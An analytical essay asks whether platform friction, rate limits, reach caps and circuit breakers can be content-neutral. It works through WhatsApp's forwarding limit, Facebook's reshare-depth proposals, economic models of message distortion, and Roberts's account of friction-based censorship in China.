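# Whether friction, rate limits and reach caps can be content-neutral

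## What friction, rate limits and reach caps do, and what "neutral" can mean

Since January 2019, WhatsApp has let users forward a message to no more than five chats at once. The limit is the same for a prayer, a clinic's opening hours and a false rumour, and WhatsApp applies it without reading the message.

Many online services now slow or cap the spread of messages through their design, without ruling on each message. Legal scholars have also proposed that governments require such designs. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, compare them to laws against using megaphones at night. The designs are attractive because nobody has to decide what is true or acceptable. Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *The case against efficiency*, hold that slower design could ease polarisation, disinformation and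 toxic content "without resorting to censorship". Whether that defence works depends on what "neutral" means, and people use the word in several senses.

### Effort, frequency and audience

"Structural limit" is a convenient name for the whole family, which includes friction, rate limits and reach caps.

Friction is a design choice that makes an action slower or more laborious without forbidding it. In *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023) borrow Tomalin's definition of friction as any "unnecessary retardation" of something the user is trying to do. "Unnecessary" presumably means that the software would run just as well without it, since Jahn and colleagues consider some friction protective, such as the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Frischmann and Benesch list a time delay before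 a post goes up, a notice that nudges the user to deliberate, and a question that tests whether the user understands the consequences of a click. One common form is the share prompt, a screen that asks a user to read, think or add a comment before passing something on. Some friction blocks the action until the user does extra work, such as passing a quiz, while other friction only distracts the user and leaves every option open.

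Frischmann and Benesch's main illustration is the speed bump. Drivers slow down mostly to avoid a jolt, discomfort for their passengers and wear on the car, and the physical drag on the tyres matters little. Online friction similarly adds a small inconvenience at the moment of choice, which anyone who wants the result badly enough can put up with. How much a given prompt or delay reduces sharing therefore depends on how much each user minds the effort.

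A rate limit caps how often a person or account may do something in a given period. Twitter's caps on automated tweeting are an example. The limit has no effect on users who stay below it, but those who reach it cannot continue until the period ends, however determined they are. A limit of a hundred posts a day would go unnoticed by someone who posts twice a day but would severely restrict someone running a news feed or a spam operation.

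A reach cap limits how many people a message may reach or how far users may pass it on. Jahn and colleagues distinguish caps on breadth (how many others a user may forward a message to) from caps on depth (how many times in succession users may forward it). A related term, reshare depth, is the number of times people have passed a post on before it reaches a given reader, so the original post has depth zero. A message's maximum reach depends on both caps. If every recipient forwards a message once, to the full allowance of *b* chats with one new person in each, then after *d* rounds it has reached at most *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* people. With a depth of three, that is 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 people for a breadth of five and three people for a breadth of one.

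A real limit can fall into more than one category. WhatsApp's forwarding limit caps reach for casual users but only adds friction for determined ones. It applies to each act of forwarding, so a user can forward a message to five chats and then forward it again to five more. In April 2020 the company lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded many times. MacRumors (2020) pointed out that users could still forward these messages en masse, though it would take much repetitive manual effort.

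### What the operator has to know

Platforms more often remove a post, label it with context from a fact-checker, or demote it, which means placing it lower in people's feeds. Unlike the five-chat ceiling, each of these requires a person or software to first classify the post as false, abusive, or about a topic the platform has decided to play down.

Friction is not always content-neutral, though. Several of the examples that Jahn and colleagues collect work like structural limits but are triggered by a judgment about content. Twitter tested a prompt asking users to review a reply before sending it, but only where its software had detected harmful language. It also showed a distracting label to users about to share links to state-affiliated media. Facebook reduces the reach of accounts that repeatedly post misinformation, which requires someone to decide what counts as misinformation. Whether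 a measure is neutral depends on what the operator must know before applying it. Frischmann and Benesch accept that this applies to their own proposal, and that only some friction rules would count as content-neutral in American law and so receive more lenient judicial review.

### Neutral rule, neutral purpose, neutral effect

A rule is neutral if someone can apply it without knowing what a message says. WhatsApp has little choice but to use neutral rules, because its chats are end-to-end encrypted. Only the people in a conversation can read it, so the company cannot enforce a rule that depends on the words. The stricter 2020 limit is also neutral, since it depends on how often people have forwarded a message.

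A rule has a neutral purpose if the reason for it does not depend on approving or disapproving of particular messages. WhatsApp's stated reasons for limiting forwarding changed between 2018 and 2020. *More changes to forwarding* (2018) gave only one reason, which was to keep the app a place for private conversation with close contacts. That is a preference about the kind of service to run, and it favours no message over another of the same kind. In April 2020 WhatsApp repeated that reason but added that heavy forwarding "can contribute to the spread of misinformation", while granting that many users forward things they find helpful, funny or meaningful. Slowing misinformation is a less clearly neutral aim because, although it takes no side between political opinions, it rests on disapproval of a class of messages.

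A limit is neutral in effect if it burdens different views, topics and speakers in equal proportion. A limit can be neutral in its rule and its purpose and still burden some of them far more than others.

Suppose a town is about to vote on closing its main street to cars. An organiser for the shopkeepers, who oppose the plan, belongs to five trade chats with 200 members each. An organiser for the parents, who support it, belongs to twenty school chats with 50 members each. No one is in two chats, so each organiser can reach 1,000 people with a single forward. Then the app limits each forward to five chats because its servers are overloaded. The shopkeepers' organiser can still reach 1,000 people with one forward, but the parents' organiser now reaches only 250 and must forward the message three more times to reach the rest. The limit burdens only the parents' side, even though nobody at the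 company has read a message or has a view about the street.

The example also shows why nobody can tell the rule's purpose from its wording. If the company had chosen five because its owner opposed the closure and knew how the parents organised, the wording would be the same.

Whether the effect is unequal depends on the baseline. If the app had no forward button, the shopkeepers' organiser would have to paste the message by hand five times and the parents' organiser twenty times. A button with a limit of five per use cuts this to one action for the shopkeepers and four for the parents, a reduction of four-fifths for each. The limit therefore helps both groups in equal proportion compared with no forwarding, although it hurts only the parents compared with unlimited forwarding. Someone who complains of an unequal effect has to say why one baseline is fairer, because the arithmetic is correct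 for both.

### Where the distinction comes from

Political philosophers met the same difficulty earlier, when they asked whether a government may favour some "conceptions of the good", meaning views about what makes a life worth living, over others. Arneson (2003), a critic of neutrality, writes in *Liberal neutrality on the good* that its supporters see it as the natural extension of religious tolerance, with the state taking no side between ways of life, just as it takes none between churches. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, defended liberals against the charge that their supposedly neutral state favours individualists. He distinguished justificatory neutrality, which concerns the reasons for a policy, from consequential neutrality, which concerns its results.

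Most defenders of neutrality judge a policy by the reasons for it rather than by its effects. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, draws on Kymlicka and Arneson to explain why neutrality of effect looked hopeless. Basic liberties let people leave boring or unpopular ways of life, which makes it harder for those ways of life to survive. A fair distribution of income makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. If equal effects were the test, almost every policy would fail it, including the ones liberals are least willing to give up. According to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perfectionism, the view that the state may promote good ways of life, supporters of neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, though Wall has argued that they do so too quickly. Complaints that forwarding limits have unequal effects probably have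 a similar weakness, since they are nearly always true.

(Correction: the last sentence above contains stray words. It should read: "For forwarding limits, complaints of unequal effect carry a similar weakness: they are nearly always true.")

A complaint about unequal effects is convincing only if the critic says how large the inequality is, what baseline it is measured against, and why the people it disadvantages are owed something better.

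Judging neutrality only by reasons, by contrast, lets too much through. Patten gives the example of legislators who establish the majority religion because they expect the association to make citizens respect the state more. They have no opinion on whether the religion is true. Their reason is neutral, but the state now officially prefers one religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* adds that officials have mixed motives and do not always reveal them, so some philosophers apply the test to the justification that officials give in public. A company's blog post about a forwarding limit is a public justification of this kind and, like a minister's speech, may not reveal the actual motives.

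Patten's solution is to judge neutrality by the policy itself. He divides policy-making into intentions, policy and effects, which correspond roughly to purpose, rule and effect, and argues that philosophers had neglected the policy stage. Under "neutrality of treatment", the state must be equally accommodating to rival conceptions of the good, however they fare afterwards. Taxing the goods that one way of life requires at 15% and those of its rival at 25% violates this standard, even if the difference changes nobody's behaviour. A public field open to any team sport satisfies it, even in a town with many softball players and too few cricketers for a game.

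The five-chat ceiling looks much like the public field, but Patten's standard requires more than content neutrality. A ceiling of five chats for ordinary accounts and fifty for verified ones would require no reading of messages, yet it would give some speakers ten times the allowance of others. Patten also concedes that his view needs a measure of what the state puts in that is separate from what comes out. His example is a philanthropist who can give two projects equal money or aim at equal success. Money is an obvious unit, but chats are not, because an allowance of five chats each is equal if one counts chats and very unequal if one counts the people in them.

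Patten also argues that neutrality can rest on reasons that are not themselves neutral. The framers of a constitution might protect speech regardless of its content because they believe, with John Stuart Mill, that free discussion reveals the truth and makes people better off. Similarly, a platform can adopt a content-blind limit because it values calm or intimacy, and defend that value openly. The analogy with the state is limited, since a private company does not tax or imprison anyone and may owe its users less neutrality than a government owes its citizens.

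### Three views of structural limits

On one view, content-blind limits avoid judging speech. Its supporters judge neutrality mainly by the rule and its purpose, and accept somewhat uneven results as normal for any general rule.

Others hold that every limit favours someone, and speed bumps can also illustrate their view. Every driver on a street meets the same bump, but someone decides which streets get bumps, and that decision can favour some people over others. Frischmann and Benesch acknowledge that bumps can hold up emergency vehicles, and they quote a reviewer who complained that local politics puts too many bumps on main roads, which benefits residents and disadvantages people passing through.

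A third group would give up the claim to neutrality and have platforms and lawmakers choose their values openly. This position resembles perfectionism, whose defenders think a state may support a sound ideal as long as it gives citizens its actual reasons.

These views differ on several questions. One is what courts accept as neutral and how closely they examine the purpose behind a rule. Another is whether forwarding limits have any selectivity, meaning that they reduce harmful content more than other content, and if so how much. It is also an open question whether share prompts slow all users equally, and who sets the limits, decides when they apply and grants exemptions. The answers may differ for AI assistants, because the company limits how much a person can ask of a system that writes the text itself, and no chain of people passes a message on.

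## The case that content-blind limits avoid judging speech

*Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal note with no year given, describes a one-month test of three changes to how Facebook ranked posts. The Facebook team behind the note, which worked on preventing violence, called the changes "content-agnostic levers" and thought them "more defensible" because they altered "the mechanisms of virality" and needed no "judgement calls on individual pieces of content".

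One measure was a circuit breaker, a rule that slows any item once it spreads past a set speed. Another showed posts at a reshare depth of two or more to fewer people. The team also wanted to stop using a ranking model called "Downstream Share MSI", which, judging by its name, favoured posts likely to set off further resharing. (MSI stands for Meaningful Social Interaction, Facebook's measure of engagement.) Facebook had already dropped this model for posts that its software classed as civic or health content. The team proposed making the rule content-neutral by dropping the model for every post, mainly because the civic classifier, the software that picks out political and social topics, missed too much in many of the countries concerned.

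The team's practical argument was that Facebook's fact-checkers and classifiers left gaps in what the company called At-Risk Countries. Fact-checkers have to know the local language and classifiers have to learn it from examples, but counting reshares works the same way in Sinhala, Amharic and English. The team reported that in crises such as those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, content-agnostic measures had the "highest recall" against content that might lead to violence.

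Recall is the share of harmful posts that a measure catches. A good measure must also be selective, since switching Facebook off for a week would catch every harmful post. The team evidently saw this problem, because it planned to track "Essential Content" alongside misinformation and inflammatory posts, as well as growth measures such as the number of sessions. In the comments, a colleague pointed out that the evidence linking reshare depth to misinformation came only from the United States, which the test left out. Someone replied that the experiment would give more robust data, and cited earlier launches in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

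"More defensible" is ambiguous. Facebook could more easily defend such a rule in public, since nobody can point to a post the company singled out. The rule may also be fairer, because a biased moderator has no chance to act on that bias. The team did not distinguish between these two advantages, and only fairness gives people outside Facebook a reason to accept the rule.

### Two shares, then copy and paste

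Frances Haugen, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, gave internal documents to the press and testified before the US Senate in 2021. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns for less harmful product design, based a single demand on her evidence. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, it asked Facebook to remove the reshare button from a post after two levels of sharing. A post could go to a user's friends and then to their friends, but anyone who wanted to send it further would have to copy and paste it.

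The argument is that the product is more to blame than the posts. On this view, Facebook rewarded whatever drew the strongest reaction, and political parties in Spain, Poland and India had turned to more extreme messages to compete. Hiring more fact-checkers would not change that incentive. The Center for Humane Technology suggested that with a cap on depth, an outrage-inducing post might reach a few hundred people instead of millions. Much like Facebook's own team, it thought the change was most urgent in countries with less content moderation.

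Its main evidence was a remark in *The Wall Street Journal*'s podcast series on the documents that a post reshared twenty times in a row was at least ten times more likely to contain nudity, violence, hate speech or misinformation than one nobody had reshared. If that is right, a platform can separate much of the bad content from the good by counting reshares, without reading any of it.

The Center for Humane Technology conceded that the cap would also keep some entertaining and informative posts from spreading as far or as fast. Facebook would lose money too. The letter quotes the newspaper's account of a senior data scientist who proposed abolishing the reshare button, an idea that was "dead on arrival" because of the expected damage to the business. Supporters of the cap can fairly conclude that respect for free speech was not why Facebook kept the button.

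Still, the demand is neutral only in the rule it proposes. The campaigners wanted fewer harmful posts, and Facebook's team would have counted a fall in inflammatory content as success, which meant someone had to decide which posts were inflammatory. A depth cap avoids ruling on a particular person's post, even though the people who want it have a view about content. That is still worthwhile, because a user whose post stops at depth two faces the same rule as everyone else, and the post can't have been stopped because a moderator misread a joke or disliked the user's politics.

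### The megaphone and the march permit

Frischmann and Benesch point out that cities have for decades restricted when, where and how loudly people may speak in public. Someone on a park bench may object to a loudspeaker's volume whether it is playing jazz, rap or a sermon. A city that requires a permit for a march has to know the route and the hour, but it doesn't need to read the placards. Frischmann and Benesch argue that such rules govern "freedom of reach", the attempt to capture other people's attention, and leave everyone free to say what they like.

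Frischmann and Benesch apply the idea to several hypothetical designs. One would delay messages according to how well people know each other, with no delay between close contacts, seconds between acquaintances and minutes between strangers. They regard this as neutral because the delay depends on the relationship between speaker and listener, not on who they are or what they say.

They illustrate their theory with a pasture shared by several herders, where too many sheep exhaust the grass, sheep and donkeys fight, and the animals give off methane and bad smells. They write that rules on time, place and manner suit crowding and clashes between users but fit badly where the harm comes from what users produce, because online such a rule will almost always have to look at content. A false rumour seems to be a harm of that last kind, because it does damage through what people come to believe.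 Yet they treat WhatsApp's forwarding limit as content-neutral while listing less misinformation among its purposes. They could reply that speed is the danger, since a panic can spread faster than any correction. That reply works for a rumour about kidnappers, but less well for a false health claim that circulates for years.

To compare measures, Frischmann and Benesch ask six questions about each. Their answers for three of their examples run roughly as follows.

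| Question | Speed bump | WhatsApp forwarding limit | iPhone location setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the friction? | A jolt and wear on the car | A ceiling on forwarding | An extra step, a warning and red text |
| What does it do to people? | Drivers slow down or change route | Reaching a large audience takes longer and more work | Users hesitate to turn tracking off |
| How does the design cause it? | Height and shape of the bump | Code linking the app and its servers | Layout and colour of the menu |
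| What is it for? | Safety and calmer traffic | Less viral spread and less misinformation | Keeping tracking on |
| When does it apply? | Always, once in place | After five forwards | Only when a user turns tracking off |
| Who decides? | State and local government | WhatsApp | Apple |

The iPhone column shows that content-blindness can guarantee little. Turning tracking on took one tap, while turning it off took a tap, a warning and a confirmation. Apple judged nobody's speech, but it made its preferred choice easier. Frischmann and Benesch admit in a footnote that friction can work in "asymmetrical, discriminatory ways", and that designers have often built discrimination into features that look neutral. They also quote the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie on speed bumps, which are hardest on drivers who cannot afford good shock absorbers and on cyclists who were never speeding. Their framework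 helps to catch such cases because a rule can pass the row on when it applies and still fail the rows on its purpose and on who decides.

Garland and colleagues find that prompts and appeals to good behaviour, which work on individuals, achieve their aims less reliably across whole networks than limits on how information flows. Such limits can improve what circulates, they write, while "being agnostic to the content itself". The New York Stock Exchange, one of their comparisons, halts trading for everyone when the S&P 500 share index falls far enough, without having to decide whether the news behind the fall is true.

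They also concede that content-agnostic limits are not always feasible, particularly for the most egregious material. They are surely right, since a limit of five chats is an inadequate response to a video of child abuse. A platform that adopts such limits will still need moderators, so the limits can at most reduce how often it judges speech.

Two of the cases in Garland and colleagues suggest that friction sometimes works because it contains a judgement. In 2016 Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, changed its form for reporting suspicious people so that users could not proceed if they described someone only by race. The company reported 75% less racial profiling and 50% more abandoned reports. The other case is a simulation in which pauses and quizzes reduced sharing but hardly improved the quality of what people shared, unless the platform also reminded them of its community standards.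 In *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation*, Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a field experiment that combines friction with teaching users those standards. This may be a good idea, but it is not content-blind, because it teaches users what the platform approves of.

### Why shorter chains could carry more truth

Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2022), in *Learning through the grapevine and the impact of the breadth and depth*, offer a formal reason why a limit that ignores truth could leave people better informed. They ask whether a platform can improve what circulates "without deciding what is true and false". Their model resembles the children's game in which players whisper a sentence down a line. People hear the answer to a yes-or-no question and pass it on. At each relay the message may get lost or turn into its opposite, by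 accident or because someone lies. The person at the end cannot tell how many people a message has passed through, and believes whichever answer arrives more often.

In a simple version, each relay flips the message with probability *m*. A message is right after a relay if it was right before and did not flip, or was wrong before and flipped back. Each relay therefore multiplies the message's advantage over a coin toss by 1 − 2*m*, and the probability that it is right after *d* relays is

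(1 + (1 − 2*m*)^*d*) / 2.

With *m* = 0.1, accuracy is 0.90 after one relay, 0.82 after two and about 0.66 after five.

Suppose that each person hears from three others, who each hear from three more, and that everyone starts one message. With chains of up to five relays, the reader receives 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 messages, of which about 249, or 69%, are true. If the platform caps chains at two relays, the reader receives only 12 messages, of which about ten, or 84%, are true.

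Capping breadth has a similar but weaker effect. If each person hears from two others instead of three, and messages are still relayed up to five times, the true share rises only from 69% to 70%. Jackson and colleagues call breadth caps the cruder tool and recommend them where a platform cannot trace a message's path, for instance because the message is encrypted.

However, this simple version does not justify a cap. When flips are equally likely in both directions, even a message relayed many times is right slightly more often than wrong, so every additional message helps a reader who goes with the majority. True messages outnumber false ones by about 135 without the cap and by about 8 with it. Jackson and colleagues accept this and base their case on unequal distortion, where messages flip more easily in one direction, as can happen when ideologues push one side of a question. After enough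 relays, most of the surviving messages give the favoured answer whether or not it is true.

In their illustration, a true message becomes false in 15% of relays, and a false one never becomes true again. Each person hears from three others, and messages travel up to four steps. The reader receives 58 true messages and 63 false ones, and so believes the false version. If the platform blocks all messages from four steps away, 22 true and 18 false messages remain. If it instead limits forwarding so that each person hears from two others on average, 19 true and 12 false messages remain. Either cap leaves the reader with more true messages than false ones, and the platform doesn't have to read any messages to apply it.

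### What the model has to assume

The result holds only if distortion grows with distance. Jackson and colleagues cite a study of online memes in which one meme was changed in about 11% of its more than 470,000 reposts. They also describe how a tweet about a "street style shooting", a fashion shoot in London's Oxford Circus, became a warning to stay safe within minutes. But most edits to a meme presumably don't change its meaning, so truths probably become falsehoods at a much lower rate than 11%. And a forward button makes exact copies, so a forged hospital notice is as false after one relay as after five. If forged and genuine notices travel equally far, a depth cap removes the same fraction of each.

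Facebook's reshare button also passes on the original post, so garbling can hardly explain why posts at great depth were worse. Selection is a more likely explanation. People keep passing on what shocks them, so the posts that reach a depth of twenty reshares were different from the start. A depth cap can still help in that case, but only if false posts tend to reach greater depths than true ones. The 2022 model excludes this possibility by assuming that people pass on true and false messages equally often. It therefore supports the two-share proposal less than it seems to, and the proposal has to rest on evidence about what people reshare.

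The objective is also a value choice. Jackson and colleagues maximise the number of true messages minus the number of false ones, which gives every message equal weight whatever it is about. In their illustration, the depth cap removes 45 false messages and 36 true ones. Anyone who thinks losing a truth is more than 1.25 times as bad as receiving a falsehood should reject the cap, and that is a reasonable view during a flood, when the truths include evacuation notices. The economists can answer that 58 truths do no good to a reader who hears 63 falsehoods and follows the majority. That answer holds only if the reader trusts a doctor and a stranger equally, and the economists acknowledge that people may seek out closer, trusted contacts.

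*Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2018), an earlier version of the work, instead chose the cap that delivers the most messages while keeping more of them true than false. With one set of illustrative distortion rates, that cap is an average of up to 4.6 forwards per person. Maximising true minus false messages gives about 4.1 by the formula in the 2022 article, although the article prints 1.83. A platform that cared only about the share of true messages would allow no relaying. Jackson and colleagues add that a company that profits from traffic may prefer a looser cap than is good for its users.

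To choose a cap, a platform also needs information that the rule doesn't use. The best cap depends on how often messages get distorted and in which direction, and these rates may differ between topics. Jackson and colleagues suggest that platforms estimate them from their own data, which means someone has to check whether a sample of messages is true. A platform with a single cap must then decide whether to set it for the topic with the worst distortion, which would also limit accurate messages about other topics. Separate caps for each topic would do better, but the platform would need to know each message's topic to apply them. Like-minded clusters also complicate the choice, because if two groups distort the news in opposite directions, a tight cap can leave each hearing mostly its own version.

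A platform can check an anonymous sample and choose a general limit without ruling on what any one person said, just as a traffic engineer can study past accidents and set a speed limit without accusing any driver. This gives supporters a good reply to the charge that content-blind limits merely move the judging somewhere else. The reply is weaker if whoever chooses the limit also knows whose messages travel furthest, like the app's owner in the main-street example.

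## The case that every limit favours someone

A limit will hold some people back more than others even if the company sets it without knowing whose messages travel furthest. In *Amplification and Its Discontents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Daphne Keller (2021), a lawyer who worked for Google until 2015, counts circuit breakers among the more promising ways to regulate how platforms spread content, but she doubts that they would affect all users alike.

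### News comes in spikes

Keller considers a "circuit breaker" law that would let platforms amplify any item only up to a numerical limit, such as a total number of views or an hourly rate of growth. In principle the law would depend on a message's volume and not its content, like older laws on loudspeakers. But breaking news is especially likely to make interest jump suddenly. Keller's examples are the videos of the deaths of Philando Castile and George Floyd, two Black Americans whom police killed in 2016 and 2020. The law would hold back videos like these more than most other posts.

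Suppose a circuit breaker limits every video to 20,000 views an hour. A cookery video that draws 10,000 views an hour for 100 hours reaches a million views without ever meeting the limit. A bystander's video of an arrest would also have reached a million, by drawing 100,000 views an hour for ten hours, but the limit holds it to 200,000 in that time. It may get the rest later, after the police have given their account and many people have stopped looking.

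The limit does this because it works as intended. A false rumour about kidnappers also spreads fast, so a rule that measures only speed applies to both the rumour and the arrest video. The platform could exempt news, but then someone would have to decide what counts as news, and the rule would no longer be content-neutral.

Keller adds two possible rules about followers. One caps how many followers an account may have. If the cap is 500,000, an account with a million followers can't gain any more, while an account with a thousand can gain another 499,000. The other rule caps growth at 10% a day, so the account with a million followers can add 100,000 in a day and the account with a thousand can add 100.

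Suppose each account posts a video that makes 50,000 people want to follow it. Under the ceiling on total followers, the small account gains all 50,000 and the large one gains none. Under the ceiling on growth, the large account gains all 50,000 on the first day, while the small one, growing by the full 10% a day, needs six weeks, and few of the 50,000 will still be interested by then. A company can apply either rule without watching the videos, but the rules favour opposite accounts, so choosing between them decides who gains. A defender of the growth ceiling could reply that both accounts may grow by the same 10%, but whether that is equal depends on what one counts, as it did with the allowance of five chats.

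Limits on sudden growth matter because unknown people now often find an audience suddenly. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) found that a substantial share of the posts Instagram recommended to a test account came from accounts with too few followers to meet Meta's thresholds for sharing data with researchers. Keller concludes that limits on sudden growth would "keep the microphone in the hands of whoever already has it".

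That conclusion fits the growth ceiling better than a flat cap on views. A celebrity with ten million followers would hit a cap of 20,000 views an hour with nearly every post, while most people would never hit it. Whether a circuit breaker protects established accounts therefore depends on whether the platform applies the same limit to everyone or sets each account's limit from its past reach.

Even a flat cap may hurt celebrities less than other users, because celebrities can go on television. Keller finds a similar worry in a 1949 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld a local ban on sound trucks, which carry loudspeakers. A dissenting opinion warned that the ban would favour people who had the support of newspapers or other established media. Keller also argues that a circuit breaker would put platforms at a disadvantage, because it would restrict what they can recommend during breaking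 news while leaving broadcasters free to promote whatever they like.

### Small costs turn away the mildly curious

Friction favours people who care a great deal. In *Censored* (2018), Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, describes how the Chinese government exploits this. She distinguishes friction from censorship by fear, which relies on punishment, and from flooding, which buries a subject under distractions. She compares friction to a tax, because people can still get the information if they are willing to spend time and money and put up with the annoyance.

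*Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts 2014), the dissertation that preceded the book, opens with Google's decision in 2010 to stop censoring its search results in China. The government blocked the unfiltered search site and slowed Google's other services, so that only about a quarter of requests to Gmail succeeded. That summer Roberts interviewed young Chinese internet users and found that most of those who had used Gmail had moved to Chinese providers. Many did not know that the government was causing the delays. A minority knew and kept using Gmail in protest.

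Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3% in 2013. Slowness explains at most part of the fall, since the government had also blocked a site outright, a large telecoms company had dropped Google from its search platform, and some observers thought Google was already losing to its Chinese rival Baidu. The interviews are better evidence about friction because they show who left and who stayed.

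Similarly, in a 2015 survey of urban residents that Roberts analyses in *Censored*, only 5% had ever got past the Great Firewall, the system that blocks many foreign websites (about 8% of the 60% who had ever used the internet). The others mostly said that they didn't know how or had no reason to, and few mentioned fear. In an interview with Chen (2020), *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts explained that censorship people can get around still works because most people are busy and not very interested in politics. She added that the government can deny responsibility, because users can't tell deliberate slowness from a technical fault.

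So friction deters mildly curious people but has little effect on determined ones. The Chinese government has other methods for them. Roberts told The Monkey Cage, in *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), that it still uses fear to control journalists and activists.

The people who get through also differ from the rest in education and background. According to Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, a report on a talk by Roberts, people who use software to cross the firewall are mostly 35 or younger and tend to have degrees, speak English and have spent time abroad. The firewall is the same for everyone, but a graduate who reads English can cross it with much less effort than a farmer who doesn't.

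The same thing could happen with a share prompt. Suppose 1,000 casual users and 100 committed campaigners would each share one post a day, so that campaigners account for 9% of shares. If a prompt stops half the casual users and none of the campaigners, that proportion rises to 17%, even though the campaigners share no more than before. Only measurement can show whether one political party has more such campaigners than another.

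The comparison with China is imperfect, because the Chinese government slows particular websites and deletes particular posts based on their content. Critics of content-blind limits can cite Roberts's evidence that small obstacles have large and uneven effects, but they cannot assume that whoever sets those limits shares the Chinese government's motive.

Her evidence also suggests an advantage of friction over hard caps. Downloads of firewall-crossing software jumped after the 2015 chemical explosion in Tianjin, when people urgently wanted news, and after the government blocked Instagram in 2014, when people wanted their entertainment back. Many people will get past friction when they want something badly, as they do in an emergency. Demand does not overcome a circuit breaker that stops a platform from recommending a video in the same way, because most of the people who would have wanted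 the video never learn that it exists.

### Slowing a post as a form of moderation

Secrecy is also a concern on Western platforms. In *Do Not Recommend?*, Gillespie (2022) uses "reduction" to mean leaving a post up but recommending it less often or not at all. YouTube announced such a policy in January 2019 for videos that came close to breaking its rules. It later reported that Americans' viewing of these videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by 70% on average. Uploaders can see when a video has been removed, but when it reaches fewer people, they can't tell whether the platform held it back or people just weren't interested.

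Companies tend to present reduction as a way to improve recommendations, but Gillespie argues that it is a form of content moderation. Most of his cases involve software trained to recognise bad content, so they don't directly count against a limit that ignores content. But he also calls it moderation when Facebook shows less news of every kind to make room for posts from friends and family, because this changes what a society pays attention to. By that standard a depth cap is also moderation, since it slows content that relies on long chains of strangers to spread.

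Calling every design choice moderation stretches the word a good deal. It would no longer distinguish a company that hides its critics' posts from one that caps everybody's forwards, and most users would want to know which they were dealing with. Still, Gillespie is right that a limit on spread is a decision, and that the company should have to explain it. A published cap on forwarding meets that standard better than secret demotion does, because anyone who hits the cap knows it exists and can complain.

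### No platform is free of friction

Gillespie objects to treating unlimited spread as the natural state and a limit as a departure from it, because he sees no "normal" reach to measure against. A post's reach depends partly on who happens to see it early, what else is in the news and how the platform has tuned its ranking. Someone who says that a post lost 10,000 readers because of a cap is comparing the cap with an earlier set of design decisions, which also helped some posts and hurt others.

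Keller runs into the same difficulty when she tries to describe a platform with no amplification. Even an obvious candidate, a feed that shows the newest posts first, favours whoever posts most, because people and automated accounts can fill it by posting every few seconds. The platform must also decide what to do when fifty people you follow repost the same item. Neither showing it once nor showing it fifty times is obviously the "authentic" choice, since the first hides forty-nine people's posts and the second makes the feed nearly unreadable.

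People in a dispute can also disagree about which state of a platform is the normal one. When Donald Trump blocked critics on Twitter during his presidency, the people who sued him treated open access as the default and his blocking as a departure from it. His lawyers treated the block button as part of the normal service and accused the plaintiffs of demanding amplification.

A new limit replaces one pattern of advantage with another. A newest-first feed favours people who post constantly. A rate limit of ten posts a day reduces that advantage and helps people who post once a week, because their posts stay near the top for longer. The earlier arrangement was not fairer just because it came first.

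An experiment on Facebook shows how much the existing state can matter. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, surveyed 3,353 American users in early 2025 and, with their permission, recorded which news pages they followed. Only 28% said they typically came to follow a page by searching for it. The rest did so because someone had shared an item from it or Facebook had recommended it. On average, participants followed pages that were more partisan and less reliable than the mix they said they wanted. The gap in partisanship was roughly that between the cable channel MSNBC and *The New York Times*.

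About a week later, the economists randomly assigned participants to several groups:

- A control group received nothing.
- A "buttons" group saw twelve popular outlets they did not follow and up to twelve that they did, and could follow or unfollow each with one click.
- A "ratings" group received information about outlets' reliability but no buttons.
- Two further groups received the buttons along with information about either reliability or political slant.

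The study included another group to test whether people were changing their pages just to please the researchers. Members of this group made their choices after the researchers had given up access to their Facebook data, and the results were similar.

In the group with buttons alone, 71% of participants changed the pages they followed. They added 1.90 pages on average, compared with 0.09 in the group that received only ratings. In the three groups with buttons, the average slant of people's pages moved towards the political centre by 0.24 standard deviations, more than half the distance between *The Washington Post* and Bloomberg. Both Democrats and Republicans moved, mostly by adding outlets from the other side. Reliability clearly improved only where people had both buttons and reliability ratings, rising by 0.21 standard deviations. Four weeks later, participants had dropped only 5% of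 the pages they had added.

The effort of following a page can hardly explain these results, since the economists estimate that following one takes about three seconds, worth at most two and a half cents of a participant's time. People had lacked an occasion to choose. Until someone gave them one, they stuck with outlets that friends and Facebook had put in front of them. Those outlets benefited, so leaving Facebook as it was would also have favoured someone.

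The new arrangement also favoured some outlets. The economists chose which outlets to offer and left out those with low reliability ratings to avoid spreading misinformation. In the next four weeks, only 6.3% of the group with buttons alone added any outlet that had not been on offer, so a place on the list was valuable. Participants' choices did, however, bring them closer to the mix they had said they wanted. Braghieri and colleagues studied which pages people follow, not how far posts spread, so their figures can't be used to predict the effect of a forwarding limit. They do show that a small obstacle in a platform's ordinary design can shape what people read, even when no one calls it a limit.

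### When an unequal effect shows partiality

The baseline problem can also help defenders of content-blind limits. If every rule has unequal effects, and so does having no rule, then an unequal effect alone does not show that anyone has taken sides. Otherwise a critic would have to condemn a platform both for imposing a cap and for lifting it. Keller mentions that governments close unruly or unhygienic taverns, although people meet and talk there. Closing a tavern disrupts conversations among its regulars but not those at a tennis club, yet people don't infer from this that the health inspector dislikes the regulars' politics.

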